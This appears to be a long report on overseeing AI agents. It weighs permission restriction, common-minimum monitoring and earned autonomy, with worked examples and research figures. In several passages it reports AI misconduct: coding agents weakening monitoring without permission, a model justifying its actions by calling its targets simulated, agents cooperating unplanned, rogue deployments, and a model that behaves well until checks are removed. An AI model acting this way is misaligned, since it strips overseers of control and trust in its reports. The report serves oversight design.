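None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow this only between sessions. With either of those two, the engineer who found the planted instructions could not have cancelled the coding subagent's access during the run.

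Nearly all the systems with a stated threat model are designed to protect against agents that make mistakes or follow planted instructions. All but one are built on the assumption that the agent itself has no bad intentions. It is therefore unclear how well they would restrain a capable agent that was trying to get around them.

Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

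| Agent | What the user could control | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Allow, block or require approval for a tool | A way to stop an AI reviewer from sometimes approving actions unannounced |
| Claude Cowork | Approve access, for example to a folder | A way to withdraw that access from a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action that needs permission | A way to approve actions in advance |
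| Codex | Approve actions, or switch on an AI reviewer | A way to use the reviewer for some tools only |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | A way to approve or refuse what it does there |

Users mostly had to choose between frequent requests for approval and an AI reviewer they had little control over. In one trial, the researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without the permission that the chat version needed. The commercial agents were better than the research systems in one respect, since most let users change permissions over time.

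The researchers could not see the companies' code, and the products may have changed since June. Even so, an organisation that wants to restrict an agent's authority first cannot assume that the agent's own settings will restrict it. The organisation may need to build the gateway and the isolation itself.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. The respondents ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and a risk management framework that includes continuous monitoring tenth. On cost-effectiveness, the risk management framework came fourth, ahead of permission frameworks. The ranking therefore supports putting restriction first on importance, but not on cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing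 agents.

### Where restriction becomes difficult

A team can't list in advance every permission an agent will need for a task that nobody has done before. Advocates of restriction reply that the agent can start with few permissions and ask for more. South describes an existing protocol that sends a request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other parts of the task. But frequent requests again lead to careless approval. For exploratory work, it may be better to give the agent broad access to a copy of the system, where mistakes do little damage.

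Restriction can also make an agent less useful. Michael and Roesner note that systems which divide privileges among several models are hard to keep flexible, and that fixed rules require very exact policies. They don't measure how much less useful work agents do as a result, so a team has to estimate this for itself.

In the previous section's invented example, the release subagent costs the team $169 a day in reviews and remaining harm with the best amount of monitoring. The team could instead remove the subagent's release permission and have an engineer ship each version. That would be the better choice if the engineer's time and mistakes, plus the delays, cost less than $169 a day. For the coding subagent, the equivalent figure is $77 a day.

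This comparison depends heavily on the quality of the monitor. If the monitor cannot recognise half of the possible harm, the release subagent costs the team about $640 a day even with the best amount of monitoring, so the team should be willing to accept much more inconvenience to avoid granting the permission. Restriction is most attractive when a permission is dangerous, rarely useful and hard to monitor.

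Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people grant them when something doesn't work and have little reason to remove them later. Michael and Roesner found that new Claude Cowork sessions started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored whatever access it had. Automatic expiry solves much of this problem, since nobody has to remember to remove permissions.

Expiry does not help if several current permissions are dangerous only in combination. The coding subagent might be allowed to read error logs that contain customers' email addresses and to post on a public bug tracker. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let it publish the addresses. According to Surapani and colleagues, how to limit such combined effects is one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

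The hardest cases involve permissions the agent needs. The release subagent must be able to release software, and the coding subagent must be able to edit the login page. An edit that weakens the password check uses the same permission as an edit that repairs it. The gateway can confirm who asked for the change and which file it affects, but not whether the new code is safe.

Tracking where an instruction came from can prevent some of this misuse. Surapani and colleagues propose that the check before each tool call also cover the source of the content that prompted the call. The gateway could then refuse a release prompted by a sentence in an outsider's bug report. This would not catch a harmful edit that the coding subagent made without outside instruction, whether by mistake or deliberately.

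### What monitors still have to do

Once the team has removed every permission it can do without, its monitors should focus on how the agents use the rest. They should read the coding subagent's edits for changes that weaken the login page, and compare each new version from the release subagent with what the engineer approved. Because there are fewer kinds of action to examine, the team can examine each one in more depth.

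The monitor should judge the edit or release directly and treat the agent's explanation with caution. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and that it gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted them might mistake a real attack for a harmless exercise.

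Monitors also have to check that the barriers are still in place. The team can test this by trying to reach the real customer database from inside the coding subagent's container. It should also look into refused calls, which the gateway can easily record. One refused call may be an honest mistake, but a series of slightly different attempts suggests that the agent is looking for a way around the rule.

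When a restriction fails, finding out afterwards what happened can take an enormous amount of work. After the four incidents in which Claude unexpectedly had internet access, Anthropic searched its records for other cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A routine connection test before each run would have taken far less work.

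Revocation also depends on monitoring, because the team can't cancel a credential until someone notices a problem. If the coding subagent's credential lasts 30 minutes and a reviewer takes that long to open the case, the credential will expire before the reviewer can revoke it. For the few permissions that could do serious damage in that time, the team would need either a faster monitor or an approval gate.

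## The case for watching every agent to a common minimum

Supporters of a common minimum would keep monitoring an agent even after a team has removed most of its permissions, because they doubt that a team can know which of its agents are harmless. They would monitor the reading subagent, for example, which the allocation rule gave no reviews.

A common minimum still allows some agents to be watched more closely than others. An automated monitor might check every tool call the reading subagent makes, and a person might read one in fifty of its sessions. The release subagent would get the same checks, plus much closer attention.

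### What a list of permissions can miss

A team can match oversight to privileges only if it knows what each agent can do. Suppose an engineer gave the reading subagent a credential to correct a broken link in the documentation, then forgot to revoke it or update the team's records. The records still list the subagent as read-only, but it can publish instructions that customers will follow. A basic check of its tool calls would reveal an unauthorised edit. It would also expose the error in the records, since an edit by a read-only agent should have failed.

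Most of the evidence for such mistakes comes from individual cases, such as the unplanned internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a tester working inside Anthropic found expansive permissions and cloud jobs that ran outside its monitoring. These cases show that a well-resourced company's records can be inaccurate, but they don't show how often this happens.

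Some agents may not appear in a company's records. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. A company that assigns monitors from a list of approved agents would leave a rogue deployment unmonitored.

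Even accurate records describe agents one at a time, but several weak agents can together do what none of them is allowed to do alone. Suppose a company lets each of 300 support agents read 100 customer records a day. One agent that leaks a day's records exposes 100 customers, but if all 300 send theirs to the same place, they expose up to 30,000. Agents have already cooperated in ways their operators did not plan. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes how agents on separate runs at OpenAI exchanged help through a shared message board. A monitor has to compare agents to notice this kind of cooperation, so the company needs at least a basic record from each of them.

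Failures may also concentrate in the agents that are monitored least. An outside attacker has a reason to use those agents, and so does a model that is trying to avoid detection. Failures can build up there even without any strategy, because people fix the faults they find. If the team reads only the release subagent's trajectories, it will correct that subagent's faults and leave the reading subagent's in place.

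*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own work. In 1.9% of the public sessions, it found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a person who reads 100 random sessions has an 85% chance of finding at least one case. Reading a small sample is therefore useful even if it prevents little harm directly, because it can correct a team's badly mistaken belief that an agent is harmless.

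The US standards agency NIST (2026) gives a similar reason for monitoring AI systems after deployment, which is to track unforeseen outputs and changes in behaviour over time. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use this point to argue against relying on restrictions alone, because a team has to predict how an agent might fail in order to restrict it well, while monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted.

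Monitoring every agent used to take a lot of computing power, but more efficient monitors are changing this. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, from 23% to about 1%. A light check now runs on all traffic, and a heavier analysis runs only on the small share it flags. Activation probes may reduce the overhead further. However, the classifiers look for prohibited content, and it may be harder to detect with so little computing whether an agent has overstepped its instructions.

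Srikumar and Nguyen oppose monitoring every agent equally. They would monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. But their example of a light check on everything, with closer analysis where that check finds a possible problem, shows how a company could combine a common minimum with proportionate oversight.

### Dividing coverage between two agents

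Game theorists have studied similar problems since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms control agreements. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications that also include auditing and environmental surveillance. In a security game, a defender divides guards among several targets, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes how police at Los Angeles airport used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols.

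Suppose one agent could cause a harm of 10 and another a harm of 2. The team has one unit of coverage, enough to examine everything one agent does, and can divide it between the two. Assume the monitor stops every harmful action it examines. An adversary makes one attempt, through whichever agent gives the larger expected loss.

If the team gives a share p of its coverage to the first agent, the second gets 1 − p. An attempt succeeds when nobody examines it, so the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) for an attempt through the first agent and 2 × p for one through the second.

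Raising p makes the first agent safer and the second more dangerous. The worst case is therefore smallest when the two losses are equal:

10 × (1 − p) = 2 × p

This gives p = 5/6, so the first agent gets 5/6 of the coverage and the second gets 1/6. The expected loss is 1.67 whichever agent the adversary uses.

| Coverage of first agent | Coverage of second agent | Loss through first agent | Loss through second agent | Worst case |
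|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The result supports both a minimum and a gradient. The team does better giving the weaker agent some coverage than none, but the stronger agent should get five times as much. The gradient matters more with these numbers, because ignoring the weaker agent raises the worst-case loss by only 0.33, while covering the two equally raises it by 3.33.

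The checks also have to be unpredictable. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues explain in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* that adversaries can observe patterns in patrols and plan around them. If the team examined the second agent's work every sixth day, an adversary could act on one of the other five. The team could instead roll a die before each session and assign the monitor to the second agent whenever it shows a six.

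Korzhyk and colleagues point out that in a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it, so it does not matter here whether the adversary knows the odds.

Other assumptions matter a great deal. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Best coverage of the two agents | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
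| None | 5/6 and 1/6 | 1.67 |
| The adversary uses both agents at once | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| One agent fails by accident, and either is equally likely to | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| The monitor stops only half of the harmful actions it examines | 1 and 0 | 5 |
| The team has 1.5 units of coverage | 11/12 and 7/12 | 0.83 |

In three of these cases, the weaker agent should get no monitoring. An accident doesn't become more likely because nobody is watching, so the team should protect itself against the larger harm. If the team doesn't know whether it faces an accident or an adversary, a minimum is worthwhile only if an adversary is more than twice as likely as an accident. If the monitor is weak, the stronger agent remains so dangerous that the team can't spare any coverage for the weaker one. With these harms, a minimum makes sense only if the monitor stops more than 80% of what it examines.

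The last row strongly supports a common minimum. When the budget grows by half a unit, five-sixths of the increase goes to the weaker agent, because the stronger one already has nearly full coverage. The case for a minimum therefore strengthens as monitoring gets cheaper, as long as the cheap monitors are good enough.

An adversary may also want something other than the greatest possible harm. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker, although the defender gains more from protecting some than others. In equilibrium, the defender covers each target a third of the time. A model trying to get extra computing power might be in the same position if any of the company's agents could obtain it equally easily. The team would then need to spread its monitoring much more evenly across agents than the potential harms suggest.

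### What a coverage claim must specify

A company that promises a minimum level of monitoring needs to show that it keeps the promise. In November 2026, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed independent tests. Their proposal contains six claims about monitoring, and the one on coverage is "Monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts."

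Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each claim, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes in general terms. One unmonitored context is enough to falsify a claim about "all" contexts. To verify the claim, evaluators need a complete list of contexts, which they can't get by testing the model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore includes a company's monitoring coverage among the risks that depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.

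A percentage means little without several other details. The software team might specify its claim like this, with invented figures:

| Detail | The team's claim |
|---|---|
| Activity counted | All model calls from the company's accounts, including test runs |
| Unit | Tool calls, counted separately for each agent |
| What counts as monitored | A monitor examined the call and recorded a result |
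| Evidence examined | The call and its result, without the agent's written reasoning |
| Delay | Ten minutes at most |
| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Lowest coverage of any agent | 91%, for the release subagent |

The last row is there because average coverage can be high even when one agent goes unmonitored, which a common minimum should prevent. Suppose the reading subagent makes 900 tool calls a day, the coding subagent 80 and the release subagent 20. If the team monitors only the first two, it can truthfully report that it covers 98% of calls, although it examines none of the releases.

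It also matters whether a figure counts activity that a monitor examined or activity that the company meant it to examine. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives METR's estimate that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The exercise assessed the system only as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. "Eligible" means that the company intended the traffic to reach a monitor (Bot Mutiny, *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*, 2026). The estimate covers only one interface and leaves out agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine. The share of all agent activity that a monitor examined could therefore be different.

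GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report what share of each type of deployment they monitor, how long they take to detect an attack, and how many staged attacks reach a human reviewer. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged case before anyone reads it. A company's first monitor could therefore have full coverage while its human reviewers have much less.

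The team could check its claim by comparing the number of calls its monitor examined with the number on the model provider's bill. The bill would include calls from an agent that someone had forgotten to register, but not those from a model running on other hardware, so the team would also have to look for unexplained computing use. It could check that its records of examined calls are accurate by adding harmless test actions to randomly chosen sessions.

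Outside checks may become more common. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments of internal monitoring and permissions, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Coverage can change whenever a company adds a tool or a new kind of agent, so an annual figure could be months out of date.

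### Privacy, alerts and false reassurance

Monitoring every agent to a common minimum means examining a lot of harmless and sometimes private activity. For example, an agent that summarises medical appointments may have no power to change anything, but its trajectories contain patients' diagnoses. Monitoring it would prevent little harm while intruding heavily on patients' privacy. Storing every agent's trajectories in one place would also give attackers a new target.

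Part of the answer is to monitor widely but keep little of what the monitor reads. If an automated monitor examines a tool call and finds nothing suspicious, it can discard the contents and leave the team a record of only the time, the tool and the type of data. Srikumar and Nguyen would build privacy protections into the format of the records from the start, including limits on who can see the records and how long a company keeps them. However, an investigator who discovers a new kind of failure next year may need the contents that the team has deleted.

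Keeping detailed records of everything agents do may be impractical. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They consider it unrealistic for the bank to keep every reasoning step and tool call, and much of the data is held by other companies that don't share it. They point to network monitoring, where engineers may record only one packet of data in a thousand. A sample like this can reveal a common problem but will probably miss a single catastrophic action, so it would be a poor minimum for an agent that can make payments.

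More coverage also produces more alerts. Suppose the company's low-risk agents take 100,000 harmless actions and ten harmful ones a day. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, like that of Claude Code's auto mode, would raise 400 false alarms a day. If it caught eight of the harmful actions, only about 2% of its alerts would be for harmful actions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts routinely miss critical signals among thousands of daily alerts.

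If all alerts go into one queue, monitoring the reading subagent could make the release subagent less safe. The team can avoid this by keeping separate queues and setting a higher threshold for alerts from low-risk agents. The team would then miss more of those agents' minor failures, but it would still have records to search after a serious one.

False reassurance is harder to deal with, because a poor monitor can have a high coverage figure. A monitor that examines every action and catches 10% of the harmful ones prevents less harm than one that examines a fifth of actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them, if harmful actions are equally common in the examined and unexamined groups. Yet a company using the first monitor can advertise full coverage. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several properties that make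 AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a monitor with the same coverage may catch fewer of the harmful actions taken by newer models.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four components of effective oversight: knowing what a system can and cannot do, observing its actions, having meaningful control over it and intervening in time. A common minimum mainly provides observation. An alert about the reading subagent may prevent nothing if it arrives on a Saturday when nobody on duty can stop the subagent.

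People may also give an agent more access because monitoring makes it seem safer. Suppose a weak monitor prevents 10% of an agent's expected loss, and its owners then widen the agent's access, which doubles the loss. Their expected loss is now 80% higher than before they installed the monitor. The team should therefore publish the monitor's catch rate next to its coverage, and should not treat the minimum as a reason to give an agent more authority.

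## The case for relaxing oversight as an agent proves reliable

A long record of good work may be a better reason to give an agent more authority than installing a monitor, which is a poor one. Supporters of earned autonomy would review every new agent closely at first and remove checks as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus takes this view, under which wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

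Relaxing oversight as an agent proves reliable can reverse the pattern of proportionate oversight, in which monitoring increases with privileges and autonomy. Suppose an engineer approves every release for a year and finds nothing wrong, so the team removes the approval gate. The release subagent now has the widest privileges and the most autonomy of the three subagents, yet people may check its work less often than they check the work of a reading subagent they installed last week.

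The two views are closer than they seem, because expected loss depends on probability as well as severity. Under the earlier allocation rule, an expected loss of $1,000 a day justified 6.4 daily reviews of the release subagent. If its record showed that it was a tenth as likely to fail as the team had assumed, the expected loss would fall to $100 a day and the best number of daily reviews to 1.8. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a record can show that an agent is that much less likely to fail.

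An agent also has to be more reliable to work without a reviewer than with one, because a reviewer catches some of its mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of runs and its reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, a serious mistake gets through in 0.2% of runs. To remove the reviewer without causing more harm, the team needs an agent that makes serious mistakes a fifth as often.

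### Who grants autonomy, and for how long

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion requires a low and falling rate of human corrections and a recorded decision by a person. The agent is demoted automatically if quality drops.

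Their pilot had one AI model judge the quality of another AI system's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. It did not test whether these tiers prevent harmful actions.

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, is more concerned with who is responsible for each grant of autonomy. His matrix is a table with one row for every security workflow in which an AI mistake would be costly or hard to reverse, and each row records five decisions. Other departments can use the same columns. A row for the release subagent might look like this:

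| Decision | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Prepares releases alone, but ships them only with approval |
| Accountable person | The head of engineering |
| Gate | An engineer approves each release and can restore the previous version |
| Residual risk | A faulty release could expose customer data, so the first hour's release goes to only 1% of customers |
| Reevaluation trigger | A new model, a new tool or a failed release; otherwise the row expires on 31 March 2027 |

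The expiry date means someone has to renew the decision, and the named owner makes clear who. The matrix is only a policy, so the team has to enforce it through permission settings or manual checks.

Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the security training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that is at an early stage of relaxing oversight. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own directories without approval, but need approval to write elsewhere or submit any workflow. The developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit a repaired workflow without human correction before they let it do so alone. They expect to get this evidence from their records of failures and user feedback.

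### How people relax oversight in practice

People often reduce their checks without any such process. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August and a later survey of 115. The survey's questions about permissions went to the 107 respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission or were unsure whether they had.

Of those 107, 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably several times, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Both behaviours produce the same series of approvals, although stepping back can be a reasonable judgement about the agent and carelessness may only be habit. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then saw many similar requests and "stopped caring". Another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours.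 The researchers therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

Respondents relaxed oversight more for some actions than for others. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer. For these people, a good record would justify giving an agent more freedom only within fixed limits.

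The figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more than 33.6% have become less careful. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

Usage data avoid the problem of self-reporting. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

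Users' reasons for interrupting Claude only partly support this. The most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the second was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users are evidently paying attention to the task, but this doesn't show they would notice a dangerous command. They may also have been more trusting from the start.

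Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These results fit the argument for earned autonomy, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a successful task can still have harmful side effects.

People may also oversee an agent less because the work is complex. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, a reason unrelated to the agent's record, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

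The user's knowledge matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude took around 12 actions per prompt when the user was an expert at the task, compared with five for a novice. After controls for factors such as the type and value of the work, each step up a five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert. Experts may be right to delegate more, since they can give clearer instructions and spot mistakes sooner, but an agent's record with an expert may not hold when a novice takes over.

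Some users skip the process. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a serious failure in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

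(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the team cannot exclude a failure rate of about 0.3%, or one in 333. At that rate, an agent that runs 50 times a day would have a serious failure about once a week. The agent may be far safer, since 0.3% is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record, not the most likely one.

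Lowering the upper bound on an agent's failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many clean runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29 clean runs for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the same calculation to decide when an agent may act without approval. They criticise the common rule of ten clean approvals because such a record cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They suggest that each organisation instead choose a tolerable failure rate for each type of action. The table shows some of the rates they suggest.

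| Type of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean runs needed in a row | Average approvals needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests and reading | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic and software dependencies | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Releases, credentials and destructive commands | 0% | No number is enough | Not applicable |

The figures in the last column are much higher because every rejection resets the count to zero. They are also calculated for an agent that fails exactly as often as the organisation tolerates. An agent that fails less often would qualify sooner. For documentation, one that fails in 1% of runs would need about 34 approvals on average instead of 202.

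An agent that fails in one run in ten has only about a 5% chance of producing 29 clean runs at the first attempt, but it will eventually succeed if the team keeps restarting the count from zero after each failure. The team should therefore judge the agent's whole history, not just its latest streak. Taneja and Weber mention a statistical method that would do this, though they currently prefer the simpler count.

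Taneja and Weber never let an agent earn unattended use of its most dangerous permissions, because the effects can't be undone, even if the agent has a clean record. This restriction, in the bottom row of the table, matters most for the dispute between the four views. Under their policy, the release subagent would need approval for every release, however long it had worked without a mistake. Earned autonomy would then reverse the usual gradient only for less dangerous actions, such as edits the team can undo.

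A low failure rate per action can still add up to many failures. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions will average five failures over 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. A team would do better to decide first how many failures it can accept in a quarter, then work out the failure rate and number of clean runs this requires.

### When past runs are a poor guide

All these figures assume that each past run was a separate test and that future runs will resemble past ones. Agents often repeat similar work, so a record may contain less evidence than its length suggests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examines 456 runs in which an agent never broke a particular rule. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But they covered only 114 different tasks, and counting each task once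 raises the bound to 2.6%.

The same study shows that an agent can have a clean record of following a rule and still miss the rule's purpose. One rule required the agent to check usage before refuelling, and the agent never broke it in the 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, however, the agent checked the reading and then refuelled even though the reading indicated it shouldn't.

A clean record is weaker evidence about rare tasks because common tasks make up most of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that hundreds of clean service restarts provide no evidence about whether a system can safely replace its credentials. Suppose 990 of the coding subagent's 1,000 clean runs changed the text or layout of the login page, and only ten changed how it checks passwords. The bound for all the runs together is 0.3%, but for changes to password checking it is 25.9%.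 An agent may perform some actions so rarely that it never builds a useful record for them.

A new tool gives an agent new ways to fail. The coding subagent cannot delete a customer's account by mistake until it can write to the customer database, so its clean runs before then are no evidence that it will use the database safely.

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even if its tools and tasks stay the same. AISI found this when newer models misused internet access that had seemed reasonable to give earlier ones. Updates also limit how long a track record can get. At three releases a day, the release subagent would need about 100 days to complete 299 clean releases, and the team might replace its model before then.

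Removing the reviewer changes the conditions too. Taneja and Weber note that a record of approved actions measures how often the agent fails under review, while the team needs to know how often it would fail without review. For example, a reviewer might approve all of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting the dates or the customer account in each. The approval rate would be 100%, even though the agent had never written a usable query by itself.

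Careless review also distorts the record. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the team learns of failures only through the engineer's refusals, and the engineer is no more careful than the people in that test, 1,000 approvals without a refusal provide about as much evidence as 136 from a perfect reviewer. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 2.2%, or one failure in 45.

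The inference from a good record to future reliability is weakest if an agent behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. A model with goals of its own could work faithfully until the team removed its checks, and a policy of earned autonomy would give it a reason to do so. Its record would then be compatible with any later failure rate, and more observed runs would not help. Models do reason about whether their situation is real, as Mythos 5 did when it considered whether the people it was targeting were real.

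### Rules for relaxing and restoring oversight

A workable policy has to define what the agent's record covers and when it expires. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example profile for a coding agent that can propose changes to a bank's internal software but may not merge or release them. The profile describes the agent as reliable only for certain types of action, and only while a person approves each change, the agent's credential stays narrow and the bank keeps full logs. The claim of reliability expires after one month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially.

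Under such a rule, removing the human approval is itself a material change, so the claim would lapse just as the team relaxed its oversight. The team can deal with this by relaxing oversight in steps. It could first let the coding subagent take reversible actions without approval but still review every edit afterwards. This would show how the subagent performs without a person correcting its work in advance. If the results were good, the team could move to reviewing a random sample of edits. It could run the same trial for irreversible actions on a copy of the system.

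*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action. Each record should include proposals that reviewers rejected or changed and those that timed out, because omitting them makes the agent look better than it is. If a fault appears weeks after a release, the team should also add it to that release's record.

Restoring oversight should be easier than relaxing it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person to authorise each increase in autonomy, but not a reduction. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for checking the work of coding agents, would demote an agent automatically if its results worsened, either in production or in replays of earlier tasks, which the team might run after a model upgrade. Replaying tasks is much faster than building a new track record, but it covers only situations the team has already seen.

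Reviewers need checking as well. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes that teams stop granting unreviewed autonomy for a capability if its reviewers approved requests within seconds, never opened the evidence and rejected nothing for three months. Weber and Taneja suggest planting known mistakes among the requests. If a reviewer caught only half of them, the team would need twice as many clean approvals to be equally confident in the agent.

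Random audits are necessary because a team that stops reviewing an agent also stops learning about it. Suppose the team audits 5% of the coding subagent's runs and recognises every failure it examines. On average, the subagent will have failed 20 times by the time the team finds the first failure. Auditing 20% of runs reduces that average to five. These averages don't depend on the agent's reliability, though a more reliable agent takes longer to fail that many times.

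The team can therefore set the audit rate by how many failures it could tolerate before detecting one. If even one failure would be unacceptable, it should keep the approval gate. It should choose which runs to audit only after they finish, so the agent cannot tell in advance which ones a person will examine. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes funding continued sampling with a percentage of the savings from automation, which would make it harder to cut the checks while keeping the autonomy that depends on them.

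The login team might adopt these rules for its coding subagent:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model | Replay earlier tasks, then review every edit again |
| New tool or permission | Review every action that uses it |
| New kind of task | Start a separate record |
| Serious failure or near miss | Restore approval immediately for that type of action |
| One month without renewal | Return to approval for every edit |

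If the team changes models every two months and reviews every edit for the first month, it gets the benefit of lighter oversight only half the time. It could shorten the review period for edits that are easy to undo, or keep a proven model for longer instead of installing every new one.

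## What the scale should measure, the agent or the action

Many schemes rate the whole agent, so everything it does gets the same level of monitoring. A team can instead rate actions, as it does when it requires approval again for one type of action after a failure. The choice matters most when an agent's actions differ widely in risk.

Suppose a sales manager has an email agent that opens 200 messages a day, drafts 40 replies and sends 30 of them, 20 to people outside the company. It can also search her old mail for prices and contract terms. Opening a newsletter is harmless, but sending a confidential price list to a competitor can't be undone.

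### Rating the whole agent

Feng and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy by what is left for its user to do. Their five levels would look like this for the email agent:

| Level | User's role | What the sales manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs her own inbox and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over any reply |
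| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs her approval |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

The levels describe the user's part in the work but not what the agent has access to. An agent that files newsletters and one that sends contracts could both be at level 5. Agents at different levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same.

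Level 4 also depends on rating actions, because someone has to decide which ones need approval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for an agent to identify its consequential actions.

A score can combine autonomy with the stakes and the agent's tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

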